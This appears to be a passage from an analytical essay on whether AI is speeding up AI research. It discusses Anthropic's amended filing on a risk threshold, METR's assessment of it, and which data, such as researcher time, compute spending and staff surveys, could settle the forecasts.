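In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

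The amended filing is therefore a forecast by people who can see the redacted data, and adds no new measurement. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. It matters mainly because Anthropic's policy has to set a threshold somewhere.

### Data that would separate the views

More evidence will not automatically settle the matter. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in January 2026 on a workshop about automated AI research. The experts had different assumptions about how research works, so each side could fit the same new data into its own view. Similarly, METR's assessment led Lifland and colleagues to expect an explosion in 2027 but left Davidson undecided. The most useful data would be figures that the two sides predict differently.

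One measure is how researchers divide their time. If AI takes over more of the decisions, people should spend fewer hours directing each project. If those hours stay the same while the time spent on everything else shrinks, people are becoming the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. A company could collect this figure every month without revealing trade secrets about its algorithms.

Another is how research spending divides between people and compute. A falling share for people would suggest that AI is replacing their work. It would not by itself show whether experiments had become the bottleneck, because AI systems doing research run on the same chips as the experiments they design. The company would have to report separately how much compute goes to each. Reporting this would also test Tadepalli's explanation of the doubling, and with it Davidson's view of the second stage.

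The index could show whether the speedup is a single late gain from reasoning models or a loop that feeds on itself. Scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate after a single gain, but at three and then four times the old rate in an accelerating loop. After a year of data, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so telling the two apart will take either more time or harder benchmarks than Anthropic has now.

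Staff surveys would be more useful if companies designed them better. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR asked the company for larger surveys and other evidence that would show a change in progress sooner.
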